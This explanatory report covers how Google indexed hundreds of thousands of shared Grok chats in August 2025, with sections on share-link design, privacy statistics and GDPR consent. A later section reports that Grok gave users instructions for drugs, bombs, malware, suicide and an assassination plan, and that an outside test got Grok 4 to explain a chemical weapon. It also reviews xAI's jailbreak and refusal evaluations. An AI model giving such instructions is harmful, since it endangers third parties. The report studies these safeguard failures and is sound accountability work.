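# Public indexing of shared Grok conversations in August 2025

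## How a shared Grok chat became a search result

In August 2025, anyone could find other people's conversations with the chatbot Grok by searching Google. Martin (2025) broke the story in Forbes on 20 August, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations*. Google estimated that there were more than 370,000 of these chats. The users had pressed a button marked "share", and many of them did not know that this would also make the chat available to search engines.

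Like its rival, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, xAI, launched it in November 2023, as Malwarebytes' *Grok chats show up in Google searches* (2025) notes. xAI built Grok into X, Musk's social network, and Grok could draw on live posts there for its answers, as Yan, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *ShareChat* (2025), a study of shared chatbot conversations. Grok also had its own website, grok.com, which hosted the chats that Google found.

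### From the button to the results page

Nathan Lambert, a computational scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, had Grok write a summary of his blog posts for his team. Although he works on AI, he didn't expect the share button to make the chat appear in search results.

When a user such as Lambert pressed "share", Grok created a web page with a copy of the conversation at its own address under grok.com/share. The user could send this address, called the share link, by email, text message or any other means. Martin found no warning or disclaimer at this step. Nor did Fortune's reporter, Nolan (2025), who contrasted Grok with ChatGPT on this point in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. Lambert learned from Forbes that Google had indexed his prompt and Grok's reply, meaning that Google had stored the page so that it could appear in search results. Carissa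 Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, called the lack of notice "problematic" in the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*. xAI could easily have added a warning beside the button, but it would not have protected everyone. ChatGPT's version asked users to opt in and carried a disclaimer, and Google still indexed thousands of their chats.

Anyone with the address could open Lambert's page. Its appearance in search results shows this, because a search engine's crawler, the program that visits web pages automatically by following links and lists of addresses, does not log in to anything. If xAI had required a login and let Lambert name the people allowed in, his team could have read the summary but the crawler could not. An expiry date would have helped less. A link that expires after a week could still appear in Google on the second day, but after it expired the search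 result would no longer open the chat, and a chat its author had forgotten would not stay public for months.

At some point a crawler found the address and Google indexed the page. Even at this stage, a noindex instruction, one line of code telling search engines not to list a page, could have kept it out of the results.

A query that begins with "site:" limits a search to one website or part of one. On 21 August, Tamara (2025) published the query `site:https://grok.com/share` in *Google is indexing shared Grok conversations*, a note on a marketing firm's website, and reported results as new as the day before. Someone typing that query did not need to know Lambert or to have received a link from him. Adding a surname, an employer or an illness would narrow the results.

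By then, the remaining remedy is de-indexing, the removal of a page from search results. It is a weak remedy because only the site's owner can take the page off the web, and other search engines may keep listing it after Google stops. Copies also survive elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

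### A long address is not a lock

Share links feel private because they are practically impossible to guess. One common kind of random identifier has 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ values. If 370,000 pages had addresses of that kind, someone making a billion guesses a second would need around 450 trillion years to find one.

But nobody has to guess an address that someone has copied. *LEAKYLINKS*, a study by Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues led from the CISPA security research centre in Germany, describes a secret inside a web address as a "bearer credential". Like a cinema ticket, it works for whoever holds it, because the server checks the string but not who sent it. Web addresses are a bad place to keep secrets because people and programs constantly copy them into group chats, browser histories, mail filters and archives. If the address of a password-protected page leaks,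 a stranger who follows the link still has to log in, whereas anyone who has the address of an open share page can read it.

### What robots.txt and noindex each do

Website owners have two standard tools for dealing with search engines, and they are easy to confuse. The file robots.txt lists addresses that crawlers should not visit. A line such as `Disallow: /share/` asks them to stay out of that whole part of the site. A noindex concerns listing instead of visiting, and Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* gives two ways to write one. The first is a tag in the code of the page:

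`<meta name="robots" content="noindex">`

The second is a header, a line that the server sends along with the page:

`X-Robots-Tag: noindex`

Once Google's crawler has read a noindex tag in a page's code or a noindex header, Google drops the page from its results, however many other sites link to it. The header also works for images, PDFs and other files that can't contain a tag. That would have mattered for Grok, since some shared chats gave access to files that users had uploaded.

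A noindex instruction can fail if robots.txt blocks the same page, because a crawler has to open the page to read the instruction. Google may still list the page's address if it finds that address on another site. Google's guide to robots.txt, as quoted in the support forum thread *Google changed how they process robots.txt in Discourse?*, warns that such a listing can include the address and the text of links to it. The guide recommends a password or noindex instead. A bare listing does little harm for an ordinary page, but anyone with the address of a shared chat can open it, so even a result with no text under it exposes the conversation. In July 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found this problem with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, whose shared chats had a noindex header that a robots.txt rule stopped Google from reading.

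Grok's failure was probably simpler, with shared pages that lacked a noindex instruction. The August 2025 reports in Forbes, Fortune and the BBC do not state what instructions the grok.com pages carried. A noindex that Google could read would have removed the pages from its results, so either they had none or something stopped Google from reading it. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* relays Anthropic's statement to Forbes that it had blocked Google's crawlers, unlike OpenAI and xAI. If xAI did not block them, Google could have read a noindex, so the pages must not have had one.

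Google put the responsibility on the website. "Publishers of these pages have full control over whether they are indexed," its spokesperson Ned Adriance told Forbes. This is nearly right technically, but the control can be slow. According to Google's documentation, its crawler may take months to revisit a page and detect a new noindex rule, though the page's owner can request an earlier visit. More importantly, the publisher here was xAI. Lambert wrote the prompt and pressed the share button, but he couldn't add a noindex rule to the page and had no reason to suspect it needed one.

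### How a crawler learns the address

A crawler needs a page's address before it can visit the page. The most obvious source is a public post. Yan and colleagues found that people often post share links on X, Reddit and Discord. A crawler that reads a public post can follow the link in it. A website can also provide many addresses at once through a directory page that links to them or a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines.

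Link-scanning services are a less obvious source. Companies use them to check whether a link leads to malware or a fake login page. *The Silent Spill* (2026) describes how email providers and corporate mail gateways often forward links to these services automatically. Some of the services publish the addresses they have scanned. If a user emails a share link to one colleague, the colleague's mail filter may therefore cause it to appear on a public list without either of them noticing.

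Mustafa and colleagues measured how much private material is exposed this way. They surveyed 20 scanning services and found six whose public feeds show full addresses and are not mostly malicious links. Between 10 October and 1 November 2025, they collected 2,286,501 different addresses from the six. They discarded bare home pages and known malicious sites, then opened the remaining 332,647 addresses in an automated browser. If an address contained a random-looking string, or if the page changed after they cleared the browser's cookies and other stored data, they used an AI model running on their own machines to check a screenshot for private personal information. The model flagged 4,417 pages. The private pages the team found included visa applications, invoices and password-reset forms.

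The researchers then checked the model's work by hand. Of 300 flagged pages, 291 exposed private information, a precision of 97 percent. Of 2,250 pages the model had marked harmless, 12 also exposed it. After correcting for both kinds of error, the researchers estimated that about 5,475 pages in the three weeks of feeds, or roughly one address in 400, exposed private information such as visas and invoices.

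The researchers also tested whether anybody reads the feeds. They built decoy pages containing fake secrets, submitted the links to all six services, and ignored the first visit to each page, assuming it came from the scanner. They then logged 2,710 visits from 1,081 IP addresses. Much of the traffic looked automated, with no consistent preference for links that looked sensitive. More than a third of the visits came from IP addresses that a threat database lists as suspicious, though the team does not treat this as proof of bad intent. Theobald (2026), in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*, quotes Mustafa advising website owners to make sensitive links expire sooner or require a further security check, either of which would have helped Lambert. The researchers did not examine Grok or show that Google's crawler takes links from these feeds.

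No public evidence shows how Grok's chats reached Google. Martin writes that the links were "made available" to search engines, and Nolan that they appeared on Grok's website automatically. Neither reporter names a mechanism, and both descriptions fit equally well whether xAI used a sitemap or only left the pages open for crawlers to find. xAI's server records would probably show which happened, but the company did not answer Forbes's request for comment.

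The closest thing to data is a collection by Yan and colleagues, who searched the Internet Archive for addresses matching each chatbot's share-link format and found 14,415 Grok conversations among 142,808 from five chatbots. So thousands of Grok links had spread beyond the sender and recipient by October 2025, when the collection ends. Public posting very likely explains some of them. It is harder to believe that it explains all the chats in Google, since 14,415 is only about 4 percent of Google's estimate. This comparison is loose because the archive saves only part of the web and the estimate is rough.

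Hundreds of shared Claude chats also appeared in search results, compared with hundreds of thousands of Grok chats. Anthropic told Forbes that it gives search engines no directory or sitemap of shared chats and that the indexed ones came from links users had posted publicly. The size of the gap makes it plausible that search engines found Grok chats through a bulk route such as a sitemap, but it is far from proof. Anthropic's blocking of crawlers could account for much of the difference, and the figures do not show how many chats people shared on each service.

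Martin reports that X users had been warning since January 2025, about seven months before the Forbes story, that Google was indexing Grok conversations. He could not establish when xAI added the share button, so the indexing may have begun earlier. It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI saw the warnings.

### Chats written for the search engine

Marketers on LinkedIn and the online forum BlackHatWorld discussed creating and sharing Grok conversations so that Google would list them. Each shared chat is a web page on a well-known chatbot's site, and making one is free. A business could script a conversation that mentions its product alongside the words its customers search for, then share it to get another page naming the business into the search results. The page could also supply a backlink, a link from another site to the business's own, which search engines treat as a sign of a site's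 standing.

Satish Kumar, who runs the search-marketing agency Pyrite Technologies, showed Forbes how a company had used Grok to manipulate search results for people seeking someone to write their PhD dissertation. He also said that people were using various tactics to get Grok pages into Google's index. If he is right, some of the 370,000 chats belonged to people who wanted Google to find them, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

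Nobody has shown that the trick worked. Kumar, who sells search marketing, offered a single case. Forbes called the effectiveness of such efforts unclear and gave no rankings from before and after. Nolan thought the pages might help a business's Google ranking, but that Google might also treat them as spam and rank the business lower.

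## What the indexed chats revealed about users

Marketers wrote some of the indexed chats as advertisements, so the total is a poor guide to how many people had something private exposed. The total is also uncertain. A day after Martin reported Google's estimate of more than 370,000, the BBC searched and got an estimate of nearly 300,000. Someone may have started removing pages, but Google's estimates are rough enough that the number could have changed without any removals.

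Both figures count chats rather than people, so a user who shared ten chats would be counted ten times. Andrew Clifford, a British journalist, had several chats in Google's index. One chat can also expose two people, such as when a user asks about a spouse's illness.

The figures don't measure how many chats were sensitive either. Yan and colleagues had an AI model sort the messages in their archived Grok conversations by purpose. It classed about 43 percent of the messages as seeking information and 11 percent as writing tasks. At least half of the conversations consisted of one prompt and one reply. Many such chats would not embarrass anyone. Nolan wrote in Fortune of "hundreds of sensitive prompts" but did not explain the count, and nobody has published a rate based on a random sample of the Grok pages.

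### What reporters saw

Reporters read only the chats that their searches turned up, so their accounts show what kinds of material were public but not how common each was. Forbes found intimate questions about medicine and psychology. Some chats gave the user's name and personal details, and at least one contained a password. The BBC saw requests for weight-loss meal plans and detailed questions about medical conditions. It also saw a user ask Grok to create a secure password, which would be unsafe to use because the chat was public. Fortune mentioned chats containing business details.

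Visitors to the shared pages could also open images, spreadsheets and text documents that users had uploaded. These files may have been riskier than the typed questions, where users chose what to include. A spreadsheet can hold hundreds of rows about customers or colleagues who have never used Grok, but no reporter described what a particular spreadsheet contained.

The shared pages may have hidden users' account details, as the BBC noted, but a prompt can still identify the person who wrote it. Forbes identified and contacted two users, Nathan Lambert and Clifford, and neither had known his chats were public.

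Clifford had used Grok to summarise newspaper front pages and write tweets for his website, Sentinel Current. He told Forbes that he would be "a bit peeved" but that the chats held nothing that shouldn't be there. He has since switched to Google's Gemini. Lambert's chat was just as harmless, but he was surprised that Grok gave no warning even after the uproar over ChatGPT's indexed chats earlier that month.

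Two people are too few to show how most users understood the button, and users with embarrassing chats have good reason to avoid reporters. But one of these men is a journalist and the other an AI researcher, so if they misunderstood the button, many less experienced users probably did too.

### How often shared chats contain private data

The best measurement comes from chatbots other than Grok. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, analysed 100,342 shared conversations. The researchers collected them in August 2025, the month of the Forbes story, from sources including web archives and search indexes. Of these, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot.

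The team kept only what users had typed. Software first replaced details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. A language model running on the team's own machine then looked for private details that have no fixed format, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. It scored each finding from 1 to 4 on three scales:

- Sensitivity is the harm that disclosure could cause.
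- Identifiability is how directly the detail points to one person.
- Exposure is whether the private detail itself appears or the user only refers to it.

A finding with no score above 2 was low risk, and a 4 on any scale made it high risk. Even a high-risk finding need not reveal anything. For example, a question about the format of US Social Security numbers gets 4 for sensitivity but only 1 for exposure. The team reserved a "critical" level for the actual disclosure of the most sensitive data, including health data and data about children. A message containing the user's own Social Security number gets 4 for both sensitivity and exposure and is critical.

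The model found 9,623 privacy issues in 8,131 conversations, or about 8 percent of the total. Most issues involved a single type of data, and these were the main types:

| Type of data | Issues |
|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 |
| Names, jobs, family and other profile details | 2,217 |
| Official and account identifiers | 1,030 |
| Contact details | 829 |
| Financial details | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
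| Passwords, access tokens and similar secrets | 250 |

About three quarters of the issues were low risk, typically isolated details that would not identify anyone by themselves. The model rated 1,984 issues as high risk and 247 as critical, or about one serious issue for every 45 conversations.

Long conversations were more likely to have privacy issues. The team split 2,036 of them into chunks of roughly 15,000 characters and flagged a conversation if any chunk had a privacy issue. It flagged 20 percent of these conversations, about 2.5 times the rate for shorter chats. Among conversations of more than 12 chunks, the rate was often close to half or higher. This is partly because conversations with more chunks had more chances to be flagged.

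In the long conversations, 60 percent of the private details came in the last quarter of the user's messages. The researchers suggest that people may grow more trusting as they talk, as they would with a friend, but they accept that a complicated task may require more personal details near the end. In either case, a user who shares a long chat for one good answer may have forgotten what else is in it.

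To check the model, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. The model agreed with the majority of the experts on 155 (77.5 percent). It flagged 83 chats, including 69 of the 100 that the experts considered risky, and missed the other 31. It also flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, and profile details only about 60 percent as often. The table therefore probably overstates how often chats revealed locations and understates how often they revealed names and jobs.

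The model's error rates in this check can't be used to correct the 8 percent figure, because the experts' sample deliberately mixed chats with and without privacy issues. The model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 chats that the experts considered harmless. At that rate, false alarms alone would have pushed the total above 8 percent in a mostly harmless collection.

Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. One of their reasons concerns the chats people keep private, which are probably less tame than the ones they share. Another is that the analysis of shared pages left out uploaded files and the chatbot's replies, both of which can contain private data. An undercount for shared pages is therefore plausible, but not certain, because of the false alarms.

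If the same 8 percent rate held for Grok, about 30,000 of the 370,000 chats in Google's estimate would have a privacy issue. With the BBC's lower figure, it would be about 24,000. These numbers illustrate scale and are not estimates, because the study included no Grok chats and its rate varied greatly between chatbots. The model flagged 7 percent of ChatGPT conversations, 10 percent of Gemini conversations and 37 percent of Copilot conversations. At those rates, the number for 370,000 chats would range from about 26,000 to 136,000.

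Grok's rate could also be higher or lower. Marketers' scripted chats would lower it, but the missing warning could raise it, since people who expect only a colleague to read a chat have less reason to check it for private details.

### Whether pressing "share" was consent

Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the BBC that AI chatbots are "a privacy disaster in progress". Rocher said leaked conversations had revealed full names, locations and details of people's mental health, businesses and relationships, and would stay online "forever". Web archives hold copies of many shared chats, but a chat that nobody copied need not stay online forever.

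Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher, told the BBC that "our technology doesn't even tell us what it's doing with our data." Her objection applies even to Clifford's harmless chats, because he didn't get to decide whether strangers could find them.

Article 25(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, considers this especially relevant to search engines. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* say that people should have a chance to intervene before their data reach the open internet. A company could, for instance, ask for consent or offer a privacy setting. The dispute is over whether pressing "share" on a Grok chat was such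 an intervention.

xAI has a reasonable case that it was. A chat got its own public page only after its user pressed the button, and anyone who sends a link should know that the recipient can pass it on. Yan and colleagues describe the links in their collection as ones that users "voluntarily generated and shared".

Users of grok.com had also accepted xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 9 June, which gave the company an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to publish their content and display it in public forums for any purpose. The terms made users responsible for what they typed and uploaded. A later version keeps the irrevocable licence and adds that users "accept liability" for their content.

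Sharing a chat and publishing it are different choices. Lambert chose to let his team read a summary, but he did not choose whether Google could index it, because nothing on the screen told him he had that choice. Mollaeefar and colleagues accept that the chats in their study became public only after "explicit user action", but they take the backlash as a sign that users had not understood what that action did.

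The terms of service don't close this gap. The EDPB advises companies to give people information at the moment it matters, and considers a general privacy policy on a website insufficient for a company that uses personal data in many ways. A licence clause that users accepted at sign-up does even less to inform them when they share a chat. The clause lets xAI use the text, but it does not show that a user knowingly agreed to make personal data searchable. Under the GDPR people can withdraw consent at any time, which is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable permission. xAI's terms also refer residents of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland to separate additional terms.

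xAI's case is weakest for people who appear in someone else's chat. A spouse whose illness a user described, or a customer listed in an uploaded spreadsheet, pressed no button and may never have accepted xAI's terms.

The case for xAI's default of letting search engines index shared chats is much stronger for users who posted their links on a public forum, and for marketers who wanted Google to list their pages, because they had already chosen a public audience. For a link that a user sent privately, the lack of a warning makes the default hard to reconcile with Article 25(2) of the GDPR. But the European Data Protection Board's guidelines are not a ruling on Grok, and a court could read the law differently.

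Digital Journal's *Exposed* argues that the indexing also fits the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12), which covers accidental disclosure even without a hack. This argument is weaker because the definition requires a "breach of security". The pages' appearance in Google looks like a security failure if xAI meant only recipients to find them, but if xAI wanted search engines to list them, the system worked as designed and the complaint is about the default. Nobody outside xAI knows which it intended. The distinction matters because a company generally has to notify regulators of a breach.

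Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased. It applies to search engines as well as websites. Mondaq's *Guidelines On The Right To Be Forgotten* traces the right to use it against search engines to a 2014 ruling against Google by the EU's highest court. A European whose Grok chat appeared in Google could therefore ask xAI to delete the page and ask Google to drop the result. But people can only make these requests if they know that the page is public, and Clifford and Lambert learned that their chats were public from a reporter.

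### No known case over the indexed chats

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have opened an inquiry into the indexed Grok chats, and nobody appears to have sued over them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the episode in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025), describes the chats as indexed without users' consent. However, an AI system wrote that summary, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

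Regulators have looked at Grok for other reasons. Four months before the Forbes story, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) began to investigate the use of Europeans' public X posts to train Grok's models. In February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok and published on X.

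The closest lawsuit is *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a proposed class action filed in California on 14 May 2026. It concerns trackers, code from other companies that reports what visitors do on a website. According to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*, the plaintiff alleges that trackers on grok.com sent conversations to Google, Meta and TikTok for advertising. The complaint also alleges that every Grok conversation has its own web address, and that any company receiving the address can read the full transcript. If so, the weakness resembles that of the share links, but trackers would expose conversations even if the user never pressed "share".

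xAI's terms may have discouraged a suit over the indexing. The June 2025 version has users give up the right to join a class action and, where the law allows, limits xAI's liability to $100 or whatever the user has paid, if that is more. Few people would hire a lawyer for $100. *Skaggs* shows that such terms don't stop people from filing, though a court may still enforce them. The terms also set a two-year deadline for claims, so a user whose chat first appeared in Google in August 2025 would have until August 2027.

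## What the indexed chats showed about Grok's safeguards

xAI's terms also limit what people may do with Grok, and some of the indexed chats broke those limits. Martin, at Forbes, found the widest range. Grok had given users instructions for making illicit drugs, building a bomb and writing malware, along with methods of suicide and a detailed plan to assassinate Elon Musk. Other users had generated images of an imaginary terrorist attack in Kashmir or tried to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet.

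The BBC saw one chat in which Grok explained in detail how to make a Class A drug, the category with the heaviest penalties under British drug law. Fortune's Nolan read a similar chat and another with instructions for killing Musk. The three outlets may have read some of the same pages, so adding up their examples could count some chats more than once.

Forbes and Fortune set these chats against xAI's ban on "critically harming" human life. The *Acceptable Use Policy* that xAI (2025) put into force on 2 January has other rules that fit some of them more closely:

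| What Grok provided | Who saw it | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for illicit drugs | Martin, BBC, Nolan | No illegal activities |
| A plan to assassinate Musk | Martin, Nolan | No critical harm to human life |
| Instructions for a bomb | Martin | No critical harm to human life, no destruction of property |
| Methods of suicide | Martin | No critical harm to human life, including the user's own |
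| Malware | Martin | No hacking |

The policy also forbids developing biological or chemical weapons, but no outlet reported an answer about those.

These rules apply to users, not to Grok. Someone who uses Grok to plan a bombing breaks them, and xAI can suspend the account. The June 2025 terms of service also make users responsible for Grok's replies, which xAI counts as part of the user's content. That may help xAI in a dispute, but it does not stop Grok from answering similar requests from other users.

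### Answering and publishing are separate failures

Bomb-making instructions appeared in Google's search results because Grok wrote them and xAI's website then published them. A noindex rule would have kept the page out of Google, but Grok could still have given the same instructions to other users who asked.

Journalists had already reported on such answers without using Google's index. In a letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a Vox article about Grok giving advice on murder and terrorist attacks. Vox published it in February 2025, six months before the Forbes story. Warren also cites the indexed chats as a sign of inadequate safeguards, but only because they exposed private information.

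Better refusals would not have helped Clifford or Lambert either. Their chats were harmless, and the website would still have published them.

Publishing the chats made the harmful answers easier to misuse, because readers needed no Grok account and no skill at getting round a refusal. A shared page also shows the user's messages, so if a particular wording had got Grok to answer, anyone could copy it.

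### Possible, but how common?

The transcripts show that Grok could give dangerous instructions, but not how often it did. The news reports are consistent with ten such chats among the 370,000 (one in 37,000) or with 10,000 (one in 37), because reporters were looking for striking cases.

Shared chats also do not represent Grok's conversations as a whole. Private chats are probably less tame, but some people share an answer because they are amazed Grok gave it, which would make dangerous answers more common among shared chats.

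Martin thought that security engineers and red-teamers, who deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses, had probably written some of the chats about drugs and bombs. The BBC also saw users testing Grok's limits. The chats are therefore poor evidence of how many people wanted to build a bomb. They are still evidence about Grok, because it answered without a reliable way to distinguish testers from people who intended to build one.

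The reports don't establish whether Grok had no safeguard against a plain question or had one that a clever prompt defeated. Knowing how users phrased their requests would help settle this. The reports also don't identify the version of Grok, although Yan and colleagues could extract it from shared pages. No outlet reported asking a chemist or an explosives expert whether the instructions would work.

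### Two detectors, two rankings

The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from shared chats that Yan and colleagues collected from the Internet Archive's records. They used an automated browser to save each conversation and software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. They then checked the messages for toxic content with OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, a publicly available classifier.

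| Chatbot | Shared chats | Replies flagged by OpenAI's tool | Replies flagged by Detoxify | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 14,415 | 6.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 946 | 3.1% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| All five | 142,808 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

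OpenAI's tool flagged Grok's replies about twice as often as the average for the five chatbots. Detoxify flagged Claude's replies as toxic most often, followed by Grok's. Claude's rate comes from few chats, and a handful of long ones may account for much of it. Detoxify found toxic replies in 5.2 percent of Grok conversations and 4.8 percent of Claude conversations, a gap too small to rank them.

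Grok's users may account for part of its high rate, since more toxic users tended to get more toxic replies from all five chatbots. But they can't account for all of it, because OpenAI's tool flagged Grok's replies far more often than Gemini's, even though it flagged messages from the two chatbots' users at nearly the same rate.

"Toxic" also does not mean "dangerous". Detoxify checks for rudeness, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity, so it could miss politely worded bomb-making instructions and flag a joke full of swearing. OpenAI's tool covers more categories, including sexual and violent writing, but Yan and colleagues give a single rate for everything it flagged. We therefore can't tell from the 6.3 percent how often Grok helped with drugs or weapons. At most, it suggests that Grok was more permissive than its rivals, and even that comparison is rough, because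 the Grok chats date from December 2024 to October 2025 while the ChatGPT chats go back to May 2023.

Better evidence on that point comes from Microsoft, which sells access to Grok through its Azure cloud service. Its product page, *Grok 4*, reports that Microsoft's own safety evaluations found a higher risk of harmful content than with the other models it tested and offered in the same programme. Grok 4 also scored lower on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. As a seller of the model, Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate these findings. However, they apply only to Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, and some of the indexed chats must be older, since X users were already complaining about the indexing in January.

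### What xAI claimed on 20 August

xAI dated two safety documents 20 August 2025, the day of the Forbes story. One was a framework for managing risks and the other was xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. Neither mentions the indexed chats, and there is no evidence that the story prompted them. The model card was overdue: Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had pointed out its absence in July.

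xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) described Grok as trained to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. In its August model card, the company conceded that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", and the indexed chats appear to be examples of this.

xAI reported that it had almost eliminated the problem in Grok 4. It assembled thousands of requests in several languages that showed clear criminal intent, and had another AI model judge whether Grok refused them. The consumer version answered about 0% of the requests, and about 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. xAI gave much of the credit to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to Grok before each conversation. It also used separate filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

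Even if these figures are right, they are consistent with what the reporters saw. A share that rounds to 0.00 could mean that Grok answered almost one in 200 harmful requests. The choice of test questions matters more. Under xAI's policy, Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others. Someone who asks how to make a drug without giving a reason may show no such intent, and a test made up of openly criminal requests would not measure how Grok responds to that question.

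xAI has a fair argument for drawing the line there. A chatbot sees little of a user's situation and often can't distinguish malice from curiosity. If it refused every question about explosives, it would turn away many chemistry students and novelists for each bomber.

The *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025) focuses on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set the company developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. This limit is loose, because if every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Smaller harms, such as a drug recipe or a plan to kill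 one man, fall outside the framework's focus, so xAI relies on the basic refusal policy to prevent them.

The framework also lets Grok answer some otherwise restricted requests if the information is already easy to find, "including by an internet search". This is reasonable, because refusing to repeat what is in any library protects hardly anyone. But Google was listing Grok's own answers, so the exception, read literally, could apply to information that was easy to find only because Grok had already given it and xAI's website had published it.

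### An outside test

About two weeks later, the blog AI Lab Watch criticised both documents in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Roughly a week after the date on the model card, the author had asked Grok 4 directly how to make a chemical weapon, and Grok had complied. By the time the post appeared, Grok refused the same request, and certain words seemed to trigger a filter. xAI later published instructions against misuse that it had apparently added to the system prompt in late August. xAI seems to have tightened its safeguards after the Forbes story, but nobody outside the company knows whether the story was the reason.

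Neither one person's quick test nor the reporters' searches can establish a rate. Unlike the news reports, though, the test has a known model, an approximate date and a plainly worded request. The author could not reconcile the result with xAI's figures and guessed that the company's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps limited to ones that openly stated a wish to do harm. The author also faulted xAI for relying on safeguards it had not red-teamed. xAI had tried jailbreaks on its fixed list of questions, but a persistent user can keep inventing new approaches.

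The model card's dates may also be unreliable. According to the post, xAI edited the card on 21 or 22 August to remove a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but left "Last updated: August 20" in place.

The post treats the indexed chats as ironic because, on the day they made news, xAI claimed that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The comparison is a little unfair, since that claim did not cover users' chats, and the indexed chats were publicly available on xAI's website, so no one had to steal them.

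*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* also calls xAI's refusal figures dubious, but accepts that xAI may have intended its safeguards to be narrow and that they could still be effective. This defence is most plausible for the drug instructions and weak for the assassination plan and the suicide methods, because xAI's refusal policy covers violent crime and its filters cover self-harm. However, those chats may be older than the safeguards.

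xAI has since described more work on refusals. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company explains that it trained the model on suitable responses to both harmless and harmful requests and used Grok itself to generate attacks when developing its filters. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) adds training in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, with the aim of refusing clearly illegal requests "without over-refusing" sensitive ones. Outside assessments remained poor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the index grades companies on much more than refusals.

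The rules for users have also become stricter. The January 2025 policy already prohibited circumventing safeguards without xAI's permission. The version of 14 August 2026, published under the company's current name (SpaceXSI, 2026), explicitly bans jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting". Anyone outside an official red team now needs written consent to bypass the safeguards. An independent researcher who probes Grok for the kind of answers Forbes found could lose their account.

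## How xAI and other chatbot companies responded

OpenAI had faced the same problem three weeks before xAI. On 30 July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported that a Google search for ChatGPT's share links returned nearly 4,500 conversations. In some, people described addiction, physical abuse or a fear that AI models were spying on them. Fast Company thought its count was probably incomplete. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) later put the total at almost 100,000.

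After pressing "share", these users had also ticked a box in ChatGPT's share window labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The box was unticked by default, and smaller text underneath read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Search engines were supposed to list a chat only if its user had ticked the box.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thought users' confusion about the box was reasonable, though it baffled some commentators. To understand the box, users had to know that a link can be impossible to guess and still open to anyone who has it, and that "web searches" meant Google and not a search of their own chats. Many people click through such windows without reading them. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so users could sensibly have assumed that the box meant something else.

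OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Within two days of the Fast Company story, it withdrew the option in the face of what an Ars Technica article called "mounting backlash" (forwarded to a mailing list by Holburn, 2025, *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*). Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that the "short-lived experiment" had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". He added that OpenAI was working to remove the pages from search engines, and Search Engine Journal reports that it did so that month.

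Google's search engine had earlier listed shared chats from Google's own chatbot, Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Google removed them in 2023.

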